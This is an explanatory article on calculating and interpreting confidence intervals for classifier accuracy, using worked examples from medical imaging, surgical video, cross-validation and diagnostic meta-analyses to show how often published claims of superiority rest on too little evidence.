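# Confidence intervals for classifier accuracy and the comparability of results across studies

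## What an accuracy figure estimates and how its interval is calculated

A classifier is a system that sorts items into categories, such as a program that marks X-ray images as healthy or diseased, or a language model that picks one of four answers to an exam question. Its accuracy is the share of items it labels correctly in a test set, which is a collection of items whose correct labels are known and which were not used in training. Researchers usually publish accuracy as a single number, such as 92%.

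An accuracy figure is an estimate because it comes from a limited number of test items, and a different set of the same size from the same source would have produced a somewhat different figure. A confidence interval is a range, calculated from the test results, that shows how far this chance variation may have moved the figure. A reader who finds 92% in one study and 88% in another needs the intervals to judge whether the two systems differ or whether chance differences between the test sets could explain the gap. The calculation takes only a line or two of arithmetic, yet many researchers omit it. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) informally searched the psychology literature for peer-reviewed articles that used language models and reported performance figures, and found that fewer than half gave any measure of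 uncertainty.

In a hypothetical example, study A reports an accuracy of 92% on 100 items, and study B reports 88% on 1,000 items. Study A's score is higher but is based on a tenth as many items.

### The four counts behind the figure

With two categories, every result falls into one of four cells, which make up the confusion matrix. Suppose study A tested its classifier on images of 100 patients, 20 of whom were ill.

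| | Labelled ill | Labelled healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Ill (20) | 15 true positives | 5 false negatives |
| Healthy (80) | 3 false positives | 77 true negatives |

Accuracy is the number of patients correctly labelled ill or healthy divided by the total number of patients, here (15 + 77) / 100 = 92%. Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of ill patients that the classifier found (15 of 20, or 75%). Specificity is the share of healthy patients that it labelled healthy (77 of 80, or 96%). Accuracy can overstate how well a classifier performs when one category is much larger than the other. A classifier that labelled all 100 patients healthy would be 80% accurate but would find none of the ill patients. Anglin regards accuracy as an inappropriate measure in such cases.

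The formulas below work for all of these shares when used with the right item count. Recall in study A depends only on the 20 ill patients, so its interval is far wider than the interval for accuracy. The Wilson method, explained below, puts it at 53% to 89%. Some summary scores are not simple shares. The F1 score, for example, combines recall with precision (the share of positive labels that are right) and has no ready formula of this kind. Analysts then use the bootstrap, in which they redraw the test items at random, with repeats allowed, a thousand times or more and measure how much the score varies.

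### Standard error

The usual calculation treats the test items as independent random draws from a large population of possible items. The system has some true accuracy, the share it would get right across that whole population, and nobody ever observes it. What a study observes is the average of *n* results, each of them 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true accuracy is *p*, a single result of this sort has a variance of p(1 − p), and the average of *n* independent results has a variance *n* times smaller. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value:

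SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The true *p* is unknown, so the simplest method substitutes the observed accuracy. This gives study A a standard error of √(0.92 × 0.08 / 100) = 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points, and study B a standard error of 1.0 percentage point.

The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items. Anglin's planning figures show the effect. For a system with a true accuracy of 90%, a 95% interval that reaches no more than 5 percentage points to either side requires 145 items, and one that reaches no more than 2.5 points requires 562. At a true accuracy of 80%, the two numbers rise to 245 and 983, because p(1 − p) grows as the accuracy p falls towards one half.

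### The Wald and Wilson intervals

The textbook interval, named after the statistician Abraham Wald, adds and subtracts a multiple of the standard error:

p ± z √( p(1 − p) / n )

Here *p* is the observed accuracy, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval, because 95% of a normal (bell-shaped) distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. The interval is 86.7% to 97.3% for study A and 86.0% to 90.0% for study B.

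The Wald interval is unreliable for accuracies near 100%, where good classifiers score. In a tutorial, the machine-learning researcher Raschka tested a small decision tree on 23 iris flowers, and it labelled 22 correctly. The upper end of the Wald interval was 104%, which he had to cut off at 100%. The problem is worse with a perfect score, because *p* is then 1, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. A score of 20 out of 20 would therefore imply that the system never errs. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* that a zero-width interval makes no sense for a finite sample.

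Both faults arise because the Wald method calculates the standard error at the observed accuracy, while the true accuracy is unknown. Edwin Wilson proposed a remedy in 1927. *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals* (2025) explains that his method calculates the standard error for each possible true accuracy and keeps the values that are less than 1.96 of those standard errors from the observed accuracy.

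Study A shows how this works. If the true accuracy were 85%, the standard error on 100 items would be √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100), or 3.6 points. The observed 92% lies 7 points higher, which is 1.96 standard errors, so 85% is just on the edge. On the upper side, a true accuracy of 95.9% would imply a standard error of only 2.0 points, and 92% lies 3.9 points below it, again 1.96 standard errors. The interval is therefore 85.0% to 95.9%. It reaches further down than up because a lower true accuracy leaves more room for luck. Solving the same condition by algebra gives the Wilson formula:

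( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

For study B the formula gives 85.8% to 89.9%, almost the same as the Wald result, because the two methods converge as the item count grows. The midpoint of a Wilson interval lies a little closer to 50% than the published accuracy does, much as if the analyst had added two right and two wrong answers to the data. For study A the midpoint is 90.4%. The limits always stay between 0 and 100%. *Confidence intervals*, a handbook page from the US standards agency NIST, stresses this advantage for the lower limit. The interval also has a sensible width when the score is perfect, running from 84% to 100% for 20 right answers out of 20.

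The choice between the Wald and Wilson intervals matters more when the test is small. Anglin compares them for a recall of 88%. With 300 positive cases, the Wald interval runs from 84.3% to 91.7% and the Wilson interval from 83.8% to 91.2%, a difference few readers would care about. With 30 cases, the Wald interval runs from 76.3% to 99.6% and the Wilson interval from 71.9% to 95.5%. In simulations, the Wilson interval performs better for small tests and high scores. Readers will also meet the Agresti–Coull interval, which simplifies the Wilson interval, and the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is somewhat wider but exact in the sense that its coverage never falls below the stated level.

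### What the 95% refers to

The 95% describes how the method performs over many repetitions. If many teams each drew 100 fresh items from the same population, tested the same system and calculated an interval, about 95% of their intervals would contain the system's true accuracy. This share is called the coverage. Study A's interval, 85.0% to 95.9%, either contains the true accuracy or doesn't. André and colleagues state formally that coverage is a property of a series of intervals and has no meaning for a single one.

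Saying that the true accuracy has a 95% chance of lying between 85.0% and 95.9% requires a further assumption about which accuracies were likely before the test. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to misinterpretations, rejects that reading of a confidence interval for this reason. Bayesian statisticians state the assumption explicitly as a prior distribution and call the resulting range a credible interval. With plenty of data and a neutral prior, the two kinds of interval are often nearly the same, which may be why the misreading seldom causes problems.

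Misinterpretation of confidence intervals is common. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals interpret statistical results. In one of them, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a 95% interval, and only about 2% rejected all six. More experienced respondents did no better. The test was strict, because respondents failed if they accepted even the everyday phrase that one "can be 95% confident" that the true value lies in the range. Other researchers have criticised the questionnaire on methodological grounds.

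When a repeat study is as precise as the original, its figure has only about an 83% chance of falling inside the original's 95% interval, because the repeat has its own sampling error. Many people assume the chance is 95%, and this misreading does more harm than the previous one when they compare studies. If a second team repeated study A on 100 fresh items and got a figure outside 85.0% to 95.9%, that would be weak evidence that anything had changed.

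A reader can treat the interval as the set of true accuracies that fit the data reasonably well, assuming the items were drawn independently and at random. Values near the middle fit better than values near the ends.

### The gap between two independent tests

Two separate intervals do not yet answer the question that a reader of studies A and B has, which concerns the gap of 4 points. The gap needs an interval of its own. When the two studies used different items, chance in one test has no connection with chance in the other, and the variances add up. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* uses the same sum for two diagnostic tests tried on separate groups of patients. With *p*₁ and *n*₁ for study A and *p*₂ and *n*₂ for study B, the interval is:

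(p₁ − p₂) ± z √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

The standard error of the gap is 2.9 points, so the interval is 4 ± 5.7 points, or −1.7 to 9.7. The data are consistent with anything from a small advantage for study B's system to an advantage of almost 10 points for study A's. Nearly nine tenths of the variance comes from study A, which has the smaller test set, so enlarging study B's test set would barely narrow the interval. Even if study B had tested a million items, the interval would still run from −1.3 to 9.3.

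This formula is the Wald version and has the weaknesses of the Wald interval. A better variant uses the Wilson limits of the two studies. *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Youden Index* applies it to the Youden index, a summary score for diagnostic tests that is a difference between two proportions. The lower limit is the observed gap minus the square root of the sum of two squared distances, one from study A's accuracy down to its lower Wilson limit and the other from study B's accuracy up to its upper Wilson limit. The upper limit is the gap plus the same combination of the two opposite distances. For studies A and B, the interval is −3.2 to 8.5 points, which includes zero, as the Wald interval does, so the conclusion is the same.

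### Why overlapping intervals prove little

Two published intervals can overlap even when the interval for the gap excludes zero, so checking for overlap, as many readers do, cannot replace this step. The intervals of studies A and B overlap, and the gap in accuracy is compatible with zero. But if study A had tested 400 items and again reached 92%, its Wilson interval would be 88.9% to 94.3%, which still overlaps with study B's 85.8% to 89.9%. The interval for the gap would then exclude zero, at 0.7 to 7.3 points by the Wald formula and 0.4 to 7.1 by the Wilson-based one.

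Two intervals stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds the sum of their half-widths, here about 2.7 + 2.0 = 4.7 points. The interval for the gap excludes zero once the gap exceeds the square root of the sum of their squares, here 3.3 points. A gap of 4 points falls between these thresholds, so the two intervals overlap even though the interval for the gap excludes zero. The overlap rule wrongly treats it as ordinary for chance to shift the two studies' results in opposite directions, each by nearly its full margin.

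Two shortcuts work for independent tests if the assumptions behind the intervals hold. If one study's 95% interval contains the other study's point estimate, the gap is not significant at the 5% level. Study A's interval contains 88%, so the gap in the original example is not significant. If the two 95% intervals do not touch, the gap is significant. Lytsy and colleagues list this second shortcut as a common misconception, saying it is not always true. It does hold for Wald intervals on independent items, because the sum of two half-widths is always larger than the square root of the sum of their squares. It fails where the intervals are too narrow, for instance because the items were not independent.

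A confidence interval that includes zero also doesn't prove that two systems are equally good. If the interval for the difference runs from −1.7 to 9.7, the systems could be equally good, or either one could be better.

### Two systems on the same items

Comparisons become much sharper when one team runs both systems on the same test set. Hard items then tend to trip both systems and easy items help both, so that much of the luck in the choice of items cancels out. The interval for such a paired comparison depends only on the items on which the systems disagree. Let *b* be the number of items that only the first system got right and *c* the number that only the second got right. The difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, and *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives its Wald interval as:

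(b − c)/n ± (z/n) √( b + c − (b − c)²/n )

Medical researchers often use McNemar's test to compare two classifiers on one dataset. *TRIAGE*, a review of how to assess clinical AI, describes how the test uses the same two counts.

Suppose both systems answer the same 400 items, and the first gets 368 right (92%) and the second 352 (88%). Then *b* − *c* is 16, but these totals don't determine how many errors the systems share.

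| Only the first right | Only the second right | Both wrong | 95% interval for the 4-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 32 | 2.1 to 5.9 |
| 24 | 8 | 24 | 1.3 to 6.7 |
| 48 | 32 | 0 | −0.4 to 8.4 |

The first system's lead is clear when the two systems share many errors, but could be due to chance when they share none. Applied to the same totals, the formula for independent tests would give an interval of −0.1 to 8.1. In the usual case of largely shared errors, this formula loses most of the precision gained from pairing. The variance of a paired difference can also be written as the sum of the two separate variances minus a term that grows with the correlation between the systems' results. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* uses this form for patients measured twice. When the correlation is zero, the term is zero and the formula is the same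 as the one for independent tests. In the bottom row of the table, the correlation is slightly negative, so the paired interval is wider than the independent one.

### Which comparisons an interval can settle

Whether an interval can decide between two systems depends on where the test items came from.

If both systems were tested on the same items, the paired interval can show whether one system's lead is larger than chance in the selection of items would explain. This is the strongest design, and it requires the fewest items. The result applies to the population from which the items were drawn. If a reader cares only about those particular items, as with the score on one fixed benchmark, there is no item sampling, and the only remaining chance variation is in a system's answers from one run to the next.

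Two teams may instead have drawn different items from one population, for example two random samples of patients from the same hospital. The formula for independent samples then applies, and large enough tests can show whether the classifiers differ in accuracy. The tests in studies A and B are too small. With 1,000 items in study B, study A would have needed about 240 for the interval around an observed gap of 4 points to exclude zero.

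When two test sets come from different populations, confidence intervals cannot establish which system is better. With enough items, they will show convincingly that 92% and 88% differ, but not whether the systems or the items caused the difference. According to the confusion matrix of study A, its classifier finds 75% of ill patients and clears 96% of healthy ones. If 39% of the patients were ill instead of 20%, the same classifier with the same recall and specificity would have an accuracy of 88%. The whole gap between studies A and B could therefore arise with the same system in both.

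Such shifts are routine in medicine. *Classifier uncertainty*, an analysis of published classifiers in chemistry, biology and medicine, points out that illness is often rare, so researchers enrich their test sets with ill patients to measure recall at all. If a study publishes its full confusion matrix, a reader can recalculate accuracy for a different share of ill patients. This corrects only for the mix of categories. If one hospital sees earlier and fainter cases of the disease, recall itself will change, and reweighting the published counts cannot show by how much. Reviewers who pool many studies call such differences between true results heterogeneity.

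### Rebuilding an interval that a study left out

If a study reports no interval, a reader can often calculate one by putting the accuracy and the number of items into the Wilson formula, provided the items are independent. Rounding in the published accuracy has little effect. For example, 92% on 1,000 items may stand for anything from 915 to 924 correct answers, which moves the limits by about half a point at most.

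*Classifier uncertainty* examines 24 classifiers from peer-reviewed publications, with test sets of 8 to 350 items. Only one was published with confidence intervals. For the others, the paper calculates Bayesian credible intervals from the published confusion matrices. The intervals for recall and specificity were often more than 20 percentage points wide, and some exceeded 60, because the test sets were small. The examples came from an image search and are not presented as a representative sample, so the share of one in 24 is weak evidence of how often intervals are reported in science at large.

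One of the 24 was a quick test for the purity of cocaine, which courts in some countries might treat as evidence of an intent to traffic. Its developers tried it on 34 samples. It correctly identified all 26 high-purity samples and 6 of the 8 low-purity ones, so its recall was 100% and its specificity 75%. The rebuilt intervals are 89% to almost 100% for recall and 43% to 95% for specificity. The Wilson formula gives a similar interval for specificity, 41% to 93%. Given these data, it is possible, though unlikely, that the test would label more than half of all low-purity samples as high-purity.

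Readers cannot calculate other parts of the uncertainty from accuracy and item count alone. For example, the interval for the difference between two systems on the same test set depends on how many errors they share, and the table above shows how much. Readers can still calculate the narrowest and widest possible intervals. If two systems score 92% and 88% on the same 1,000 items, the interval for the difference is 2.8 to 5.2 points if the better system failed only on items the other also failed, and 1.2 to 6.8 points if they never failed on the same item. Both intervals exclude zero. With 400 items, the wider interval would include zero, so readers would need the item-by-item results to know whether the actual interval does.

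Dependence between items is harder to detect from outside. Items are clustered when several of them share a source, such as ten images of one patient or many remarks by one therapist. A classifier that copes well with one image of a patient will probably cope well with the next, so ten such images carry less information than ten images of different people. The survey statistician Leslie Kish expressed the loss as a design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance. Anglin applies his approximation to classifiers:

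design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1)

*B* is the number of items per cluster, and ρ, the intra-class correlation, is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. Suppose that study B's 1,000 images came from 100 patients, ten each, and that ρ is 0.1. The design effect is then 1.9, so the 1,000 images provide as much information as about 530 independent ones, and the interval widens from 88 ± 2.0 to 88 ± 2.8 points. If each patient's images were either all classified correctly or all classified incorrectly, ρ would be 1, the effective sample size would be only 100, and the margin would be 6.4 points. A reader who knows the number of patients can calculate the margins for ρ = 0 and ρ = 1, but estimating the actual ρ requires the results for each patient. If a study reports "1,000 images" without mentioning the patients, readers cannot tell that the simple interval is too narrow.

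A single accuracy figure also doesn't show how much results vary between runs. Many language models choose their words partly at random and may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. The simple interval for one run already includes this variation, but the published figure doesn't separate it from the variation due to the choice of questions. Repeated runs can also lead to a counting error. Three passes through 100 questions produce 300 answers, and entering 300 into the formula would shrink study A's margin from 5.3 points to 3.1, although the test still contains only 100 different questions. *Performance of Cloud-Hosted Large Vision-Language Models on the Japanese National Examination* reports three runs of each model but avoids this error by averaging the number of correct answers and using the number of questions as the item count.

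The interval for a test result also applies to only one trained system. Retraining the same design with a different random start or different training examples produces another system with another true accuracy. André and colleagues treat the uncertainty of a training procedure as a separate problem. Measuring it requires training several versions, however large the test set is.

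## Medical image classifiers: claims of a better method

Researchers who propose a new classifier for medical images usually run it and several older ones on the same test images and report the accuracies in a table, with the highest in bold. This is a paired comparison, the design that needs the fewest items. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) tested how solid the resulting claims are, using the 2023 papers of MICCAI, a highly selective conference on medical image computing. They examined 126 papers on classification and 221 on segmentation, which means outlining a structure such as a tumour pixel by pixel.

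In more than 80% of the papers, the researchers claimed that their method outperformed earlier ones. Only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers contained a significance test. The median accuracy gain of the best method over the second best was 1 percentage point, and the median test set for classification had 500 images. More than half of the papers gave no measure of uncertainty. Of the classification papers that did give one, 12% reported confidence intervals, which is fewer than 6% of all 126. André and colleagues, in their study of interval methods for medical imaging, note that the US device regulator requires companies to report these intervals.

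### A gain of one point on 500 images

Suppose a paper matches both medians, with the new method scoring 92% and the old one 91% on the same 500 images. The new method alone is right on 25 images and the old one alone on 20. For the difference in accuracy, the paired formula from the previous section gives a standard error of √(45 − 0.05) / 500, or 1.3 points, and a 95% interval from −1.6 to 3.6 points.

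The methods disagreed on 45 images, and the new one was correct on 25 of them. If each method were equally likely to be correct when they disagreed, the new one would be correct on at least 25 about 28% of the time. At this rate of disagreement, the test would need about 3,450 images for the confidence interval around an observed gain of 1 percentage point to exclude zero.

### How to estimate the probability of a false claim

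A reader of the published paper would know the two accuracies and the number of images, but not the 25 and the 20. Christodoulou and colleagues fill this gap with an assumption about what they call model congruence, the share of images that both methods classify correctly. If *p*₁ is the accuracy of the new method, *p*₂ that of the old one and *m* the congruence, the missing counts are:

b = n(p₁ − m) and c = n(p₂ − m)

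In the example, both methods are right on 435 of the 500 images, so *m* is 87%. Subtracting this from 92% and 91% leaves 5% and 4%, or 25 and 20 images.

The false-claim probability is the probability, given these counts, that the old method is truly at least as good as the new one. Its calculation is Bayesian, so it requires a prior. Christodoulou and colleagues use a flat prior, which treats every division of the images among the four possible outcomes (both right, only the new method right, only the old one right, both wrong) as equally plausible beforehand. Combining this prior with the counts produces a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each set of true rates now is. A computer draws many pairs of rates from this distribution, one for "only the new method right" and one for "only the old method right". The false-claim probability is the share of draws in which the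 old method's rate is at least as high as the new one's.

For 25 images against 20, it is 23%. As with the paired interval, only the images on which the two classifiers disagree count, and congruence determines the number of those images. The table shows the effect of congruence for accuracies of 92% and 91% on 500 images.

| Both right (congruence) | Only the new method right | Only the old method right | Both wrong | False-claim probability |
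|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | 45 | 40 | 0 | 29.5% |
| 87% | 25 | 20 | 20 | 23.1% |
| 90% | 10 | 5 | 35 | 10.5% |
| 90.8% | 6 | 1 | 39 | 3.5% |

For segmentation, the researchers compared average Dice scores, which measure the overlap between a drawn outline and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1. They divided the difference between the two methods' averages by its standard error and looked up the result in Student's t distribution. Congruence here is the correlation between the two methods' scores on the same images, and a higher correlation shrinks the standard error.

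### What the calculation found

Christodoulou and colleagues applied the method to the 43 classification papers and 131 segmentation papers that reported the necessary figures. The false-claim probability exceeded 5% in 86% of the classification papers and exceeded 30% in 58% of them. Among the segmentation papers, it exceeded 5% in 53% and 30% in 25%. The probabilities were lower for segmentation, even though the median test set had only 62 images, because each image receives a graded score instead of being marked only right or wrong, as in classification.

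The researchers also simulated how many test images a paper would need to show a gain of 1 point. Classification papers would need a test set at least eight times the median size, or about 4,000 images. Segmentation papers would need ten times their usual number to show a gain of 0.01 in the Dice score.

The 5% threshold is more lenient than requiring a 95% interval to exclude zero. When the interval only just excludes zero, the false-claim probability is about 2.5%, because the other 2.5% lies beyond the other end of the interval. At the disagreement rate in the worked example, about 2,400 images would be enough to meet the 5% threshold, while 3,450 would be needed for the interval to exclude zero.

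The 86% is the share of papers whose claim has at least a 5% probability of being false, not the share of claims that are false. It includes a paper with a probability of 10%, although that paper's claim is probably true. The expected number of false claims is the sum of the probabilities. By the published shares, 25 of the 43 papers have a probability between 30% and 50%, 12 have one between 5% and 30%, and 6 have one below 5%, so the expected number is between 8 and 16. Most of the methods claimed to be better probably are, but a reader cannot tell which ones.

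A year earlier, *Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) applied a simpler check to the segmentation papers. Only one of the 221 papers reported confidence intervals, so the researchers constructed them for 77 papers by estimating the missing standard deviations from the average Dice scores. The median interval was 0.03 wide, three times the median gap between the best and second-best methods. In 65% of the papers, the second-best score lay inside the best method's interval. That criterion suits independent tests rather than two methods run on the same images, so the later study's use of congruence is an improvement.

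### How much depends on the assumptions

The congruence values are the weakest part of the 2025 study. Christodoulou and colleagues had no image-by-image results from the papers, so they ran five types of neural network on 12 other medical tasks and measured how often two networks were both right. They assigned the median, 67%, to every classification paper, although the quartiles were 47% and 83%.

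This transfer is awkward because the share of images that both methods get right depends on how accurate they are as well as how alike they are. Two classifiers with accuracies of 92% and 91% must both be right on at least 83% of the images, so a congruence of 67% is impossible. In such cases the researchers used the nearest possible value, here 83%, which corresponds to the top row of the table, where the two methods never fail on the same image. This adjustment applies whenever their average accuracy exceeds about 84%. Assuming no shared failures is the most pessimistic assumption possible, since in practice both methods tend to fail on hard images.

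Christodoulou and colleagues repeated the analysis with the two quartiles and concluded that their results were robust. But when a paper's average accuracy is above about 92%, even the upper quartile of 83% is too low to be possible, and all three analyses use the same adjusted value, so repeating the analysis doesn't test robustness for those papers.

At low accuracies, the adjustment errs in the other direction. If two methods score 60% and 59% on 500 images, congruence cannot exceed 59%. At that limit, the new method correctly classifies 5 images that the old one gets wrong, the old method has no such images, and the false-claim probability is only 1.6%. The researchers share their data only on request, to protect the reputations of individual authors, so readers cannot see how many of the 43 papers fall in either range.

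For a typical paper, the choice of congruence makes little difference to the conclusion. A gain of 1 point on 500 images has a false-claim probability below the 5% threshold only if the two methods disagree on 7 images or fewer, which would require nearly identical classifiers. With larger test sets, the choice can determine whether the probability falls below 5%. On 3,000 images, the same gain from 91% to 92% has a false-claim probability of 9% if the methods share no errors and 3% if they disagree as often as in the worked example. The exact figure of 86% is therefore uncertain, but a gain of one point on 500 images is still weak evidence.

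Researchers who have their own results don't need such an assumption. They can use DKFZ's *False claims estimator*, an online tool that calculates the probability from each method's answer for every image. Several of the study's authors work at DKFZ, the German Cancer Research Center.

The false-claim probability also depends on the prior. A flat prior gives substantial weight to large differences between methods, but most published gains are small. If true gains are instead assumed to vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, the probability in the worked example rises from 23% to 33%. If they vary just as widely around an improvement of 1 point, because researchers mostly publish ideas that work, it falls to 11%. Both figures are above 5%. Christodoulou and colleagues state that the probability can never exceed 50% because the new method had the higher score, but this limit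 comes from a prior that favours neither method. Someone who expected most new methods to be worse could arrive at a higher figure.

All the papers came from one year of one conference, and the classification result covers only a third of the classification papers there. The 43 papers are not a random sample of a wider literature, since they had to report accuracy, the size of the test set and results on images kept apart from training. If they were a random sample, the Wilson interval for the 86% would run from 73% to 93%. Papers that used only cross-validation were excluded, and there is no reason to think their claims were better supported. A similar problem exists outside MICCAI. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) report in *Crossing the Validation Crisis* that the leading entries in PatchCamelyon, a public competition on tissue images, were statistically indistinguishable.

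Other simplifications make the estimates too low. The formula for classification treats every image as independent, although several may show the same patient. It also ignores how much a method's score varies when researchers retrain it from a different random start. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, reproduced the false-claim calculation and added a term for this variation. They used a standard deviation of 1 point; earlier studies had found values from 0.2 to 2.4 points.

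With that addition, a gain of about 1 point remained doubtful however large the test set was. If each method's result varies by 1 point from one training to the next, the gap between two trained versions varies by 1.4 points, and adding test images does not reduce that variation. Sanchez and colleagues conclude that a convincing claim would need a gain of more than 3 points. Their estimates of training variation come from small datasets, with test sets of fewer than 200 cases, and may be too high for larger ones. The extra term applies only to claims about a method, so a hospital choosing between two finished classifiers does not need it.

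### Why a standard deviation across folds is not a confidence interval

About half of the classification papers that reported any uncertainty gave a standard deviation, the most common measure. These standard deviations came from cross-validation folds, several training configurations or an unclear procedure, and none came from an independent test set.

In cross-validation, researchers divide their data into *k* equal parts, called folds. They train the classifier *k* times, each time leaving out a different fold and testing on it. They then report the average of the *k* scores, plus or minus their standard deviation. The resulting range looks like a confidence interval but shows how much the scores vary between folds, rather than how far the average may be from the true value.

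With 500 images and an accuracy of 92%, chance in the choice of images alone produces a standard deviation of about 2.7 points across five folds of 100 images and 3.8 points across ten folds of 50. The published margin is therefore two fifths larger with ten folds, although the data and the accuracy are the same. The standard error for a single classifier tested on 500 independent images would be 1.2 points in either case.

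The standard error is usually calculated by dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of scores, here √k. This formula requires independent scores, which those from different folds are not. With five folds, any two training sets share three quarters of their images, and each test image also helps train the classifiers for the other four folds. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, explain that the resulting correlation makes the usual variance estimate too small. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical researchers, accepts the formula for folds only as a description of the scores.

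In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) measured the resulting loss of coverage on 2,047 datasets. Nominal 95% intervals that divided the standard deviation by √k achieved only 55% coverage. Without the division, coverage rose to about 87%. Part of the shortfall arose because the intervals used the multiplier 1.96, which is too small for a handful of scores. With five scores, it would give only 88% coverage even if they were independent. Roth's datasets were tables of numbers, so the percentages may differ for images.

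Eve and colleagues give the variance of the average score for the related procedure of splitting the data at random *K* times:

variance = σ²/K + τ(K − 1)/K

Here σ² is the variance of the score from a single split, and τ is the covariance between the scores of two splits, which arises because the splits reuse the same images. As the number of splits grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, but the second approaches τ. Dividing by √K amounts to assuming that τ is zero. Estimating τ from the scores is difficult, and no simple estimator of the whole variance is unbiased in general.

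Statisticians have proposed approximate corrections. *Model validation in machine learning* recommends one by Nadeau and Bengio for comparing two methods on the same splits. This correction replaces the factor 1/K in the variance of the average difference with 1/K plus the ratio of test images to training images. With five splits (K = 5) and a fifth of the data held out each time, the factor rises from 0.20 to 0.45, and the standard error becomes 1.5 times as large.

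Cross-validation is still useful. In experiments on real data, Eve and colleagues found that 20 splits estimated performance as precisely as a single test on up to 11 times as many items. The average score is often a good estimate, but the spread that researchers report with it is a poor guide to how good that estimate is. The average also describes the training procedure more than any one classifier, since every fold tests a newly trained version.

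### Surgical video

Surgical AI papers also rarely report confidence intervals, and their test items are clustered because most of the data are videos, in which each frame closely resembles the one before. Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, reviewed 46 papers from the same 2023 conference. Only one reported confidence intervals, and 39% gave no measure of variation. Of the papers that reported a standard deviation, 81% did not explain how it was calculated. The group later screened 89 papers from the 2025 conference, using a single reader, and again found only one with confidence intervals. The median test set had shrunk from 22 videos to 10.

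Of these papers, among those with clustered data, 5% handled the clustering properly in 2023 and 1% in 2025. To measure how clustering affects confidence intervals, Reinke and colleagues calculated them in two ways. A simple bootstrap resampled single frames as if they were independent, while a hierarchical bootstrap first resampled whole videos and then frames within them.

For outlining surgical instruments in 2,231 frames from ten operations, the hierarchical intervals were just over twice as wide. For recognizing surgical actions in 3,946 frames from 45 operations, they were 7 to 13 times as wide, depending on the score. The smallest ratio, 7.2, was for a form of accuracy that counts an answer as right if the correct action is among the system's five best guesses. Because variance is proportional to the square of the width, this ratio corresponds to a design effect of about 52, so the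 3,946 frames provide roughly as much information as 76 independent ones.

The way researchers combine scores from individual frames can even change which algorithm ranks first. Reinke and colleagues re-ranked ten competing algorithms for outlining instruments, for example by giving equal weight to each operation or each phase of surgery instead of each frame. The original winner lost first place in 80% of the alternative rankings. More than half of the 2023 papers did not describe how they combined their scores.

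## Clinical reviews: pooling accuracy across studies

When several teams have tested classifiers for the same disease, medical researchers often collect the studies in a systematic review and combine the results in a meta-analysis, which produces a weighted average. A study of 2,000 patients should usually count for more than a study of 50. Reviewers need each study's standard error to decide how much more, so they depend on what the original researchers chose to publish.

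### How a study gets its weight

Cochrane, an international network that produces reviews of medical evidence, teaches this formula for the weight of a study:

weight = 1 / (s² + t²)

Here *s* is the study's standard error, and *t*² is the variance of the true accuracies across studies. True accuracies can differ because, for example, one hospital sees sicker patients or uses an older scanner. Software estimates *t*² from how much more the published results vary than they would by chance alone. The standard error of the pooled figure is 1 divided by the square root of the sum of the weights.

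Suppose study C reports an accuracy of 90% on 100 patients, and study D reports 80% on 400. Their standard errors are 3.0 and 2.0 percentage points, so with *t* at zero their weights are 1/9 and 1/4. Study E reports 70% but gives neither an interval nor the number of patients. Reviewers could have found *s* by dividing the interval's width by 3.92, or by using the number of patients in the standard error formula. As it is, they can't calculate a weight for study E, and the pooled result depends on what they assume.

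| Study E | Its standard error | Pooled accuracy if t = 0 | Pooled accuracy if t = 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 patients | 6.5 points | 82.3% | 81.1% |
| 2,000 patients | 1.0 point | 73.6% | 79.6% |
| Left out | unknown | 83.1% | 84.8% |

A *t* of about 8 points is realistic for accuracies this far apart. Reviewers who cannot calculate a study's weight usually leave the study out. Leaving out study E gives a higher pooled accuracy than including it with either guess about its size, because it had the lowest score.

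### Studies lost to pooling

Reviewers of diagnostic tests usually pool sensitivity (recall) and specificity instead of accuracy, which requires all four counts of the confusion matrix. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (*The Role of Machine Learning in Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson Disease*, 2025) reviewed 38 studies of classifiers that diagnose or predict problems with memory and thinking in people with Parkinson disease. They pooled only 12, which they attribute to limited reporting of the counts, sensitivity and specificity. Elsewhere they also cite differences in methods and outcome measures, so poor reporting may not fully explain why the other 26 were left out.

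Other reviewers have had the same trouble. Gatta, Gatta and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for diagnosis of malignant thyroid nodules based on thyroid ultrasound*, included 27 studies, but only 18 gave the four counts. *Deep learning models for pancreatic cancer detection on CT* excluded nine studies that lacked these data and pooled 15. *Artificial intelligence in endoscopic prediction of submucosal invasion in gastric neoplasms* reports losing only one study of eight. These examples are too few to establish a typical rate.

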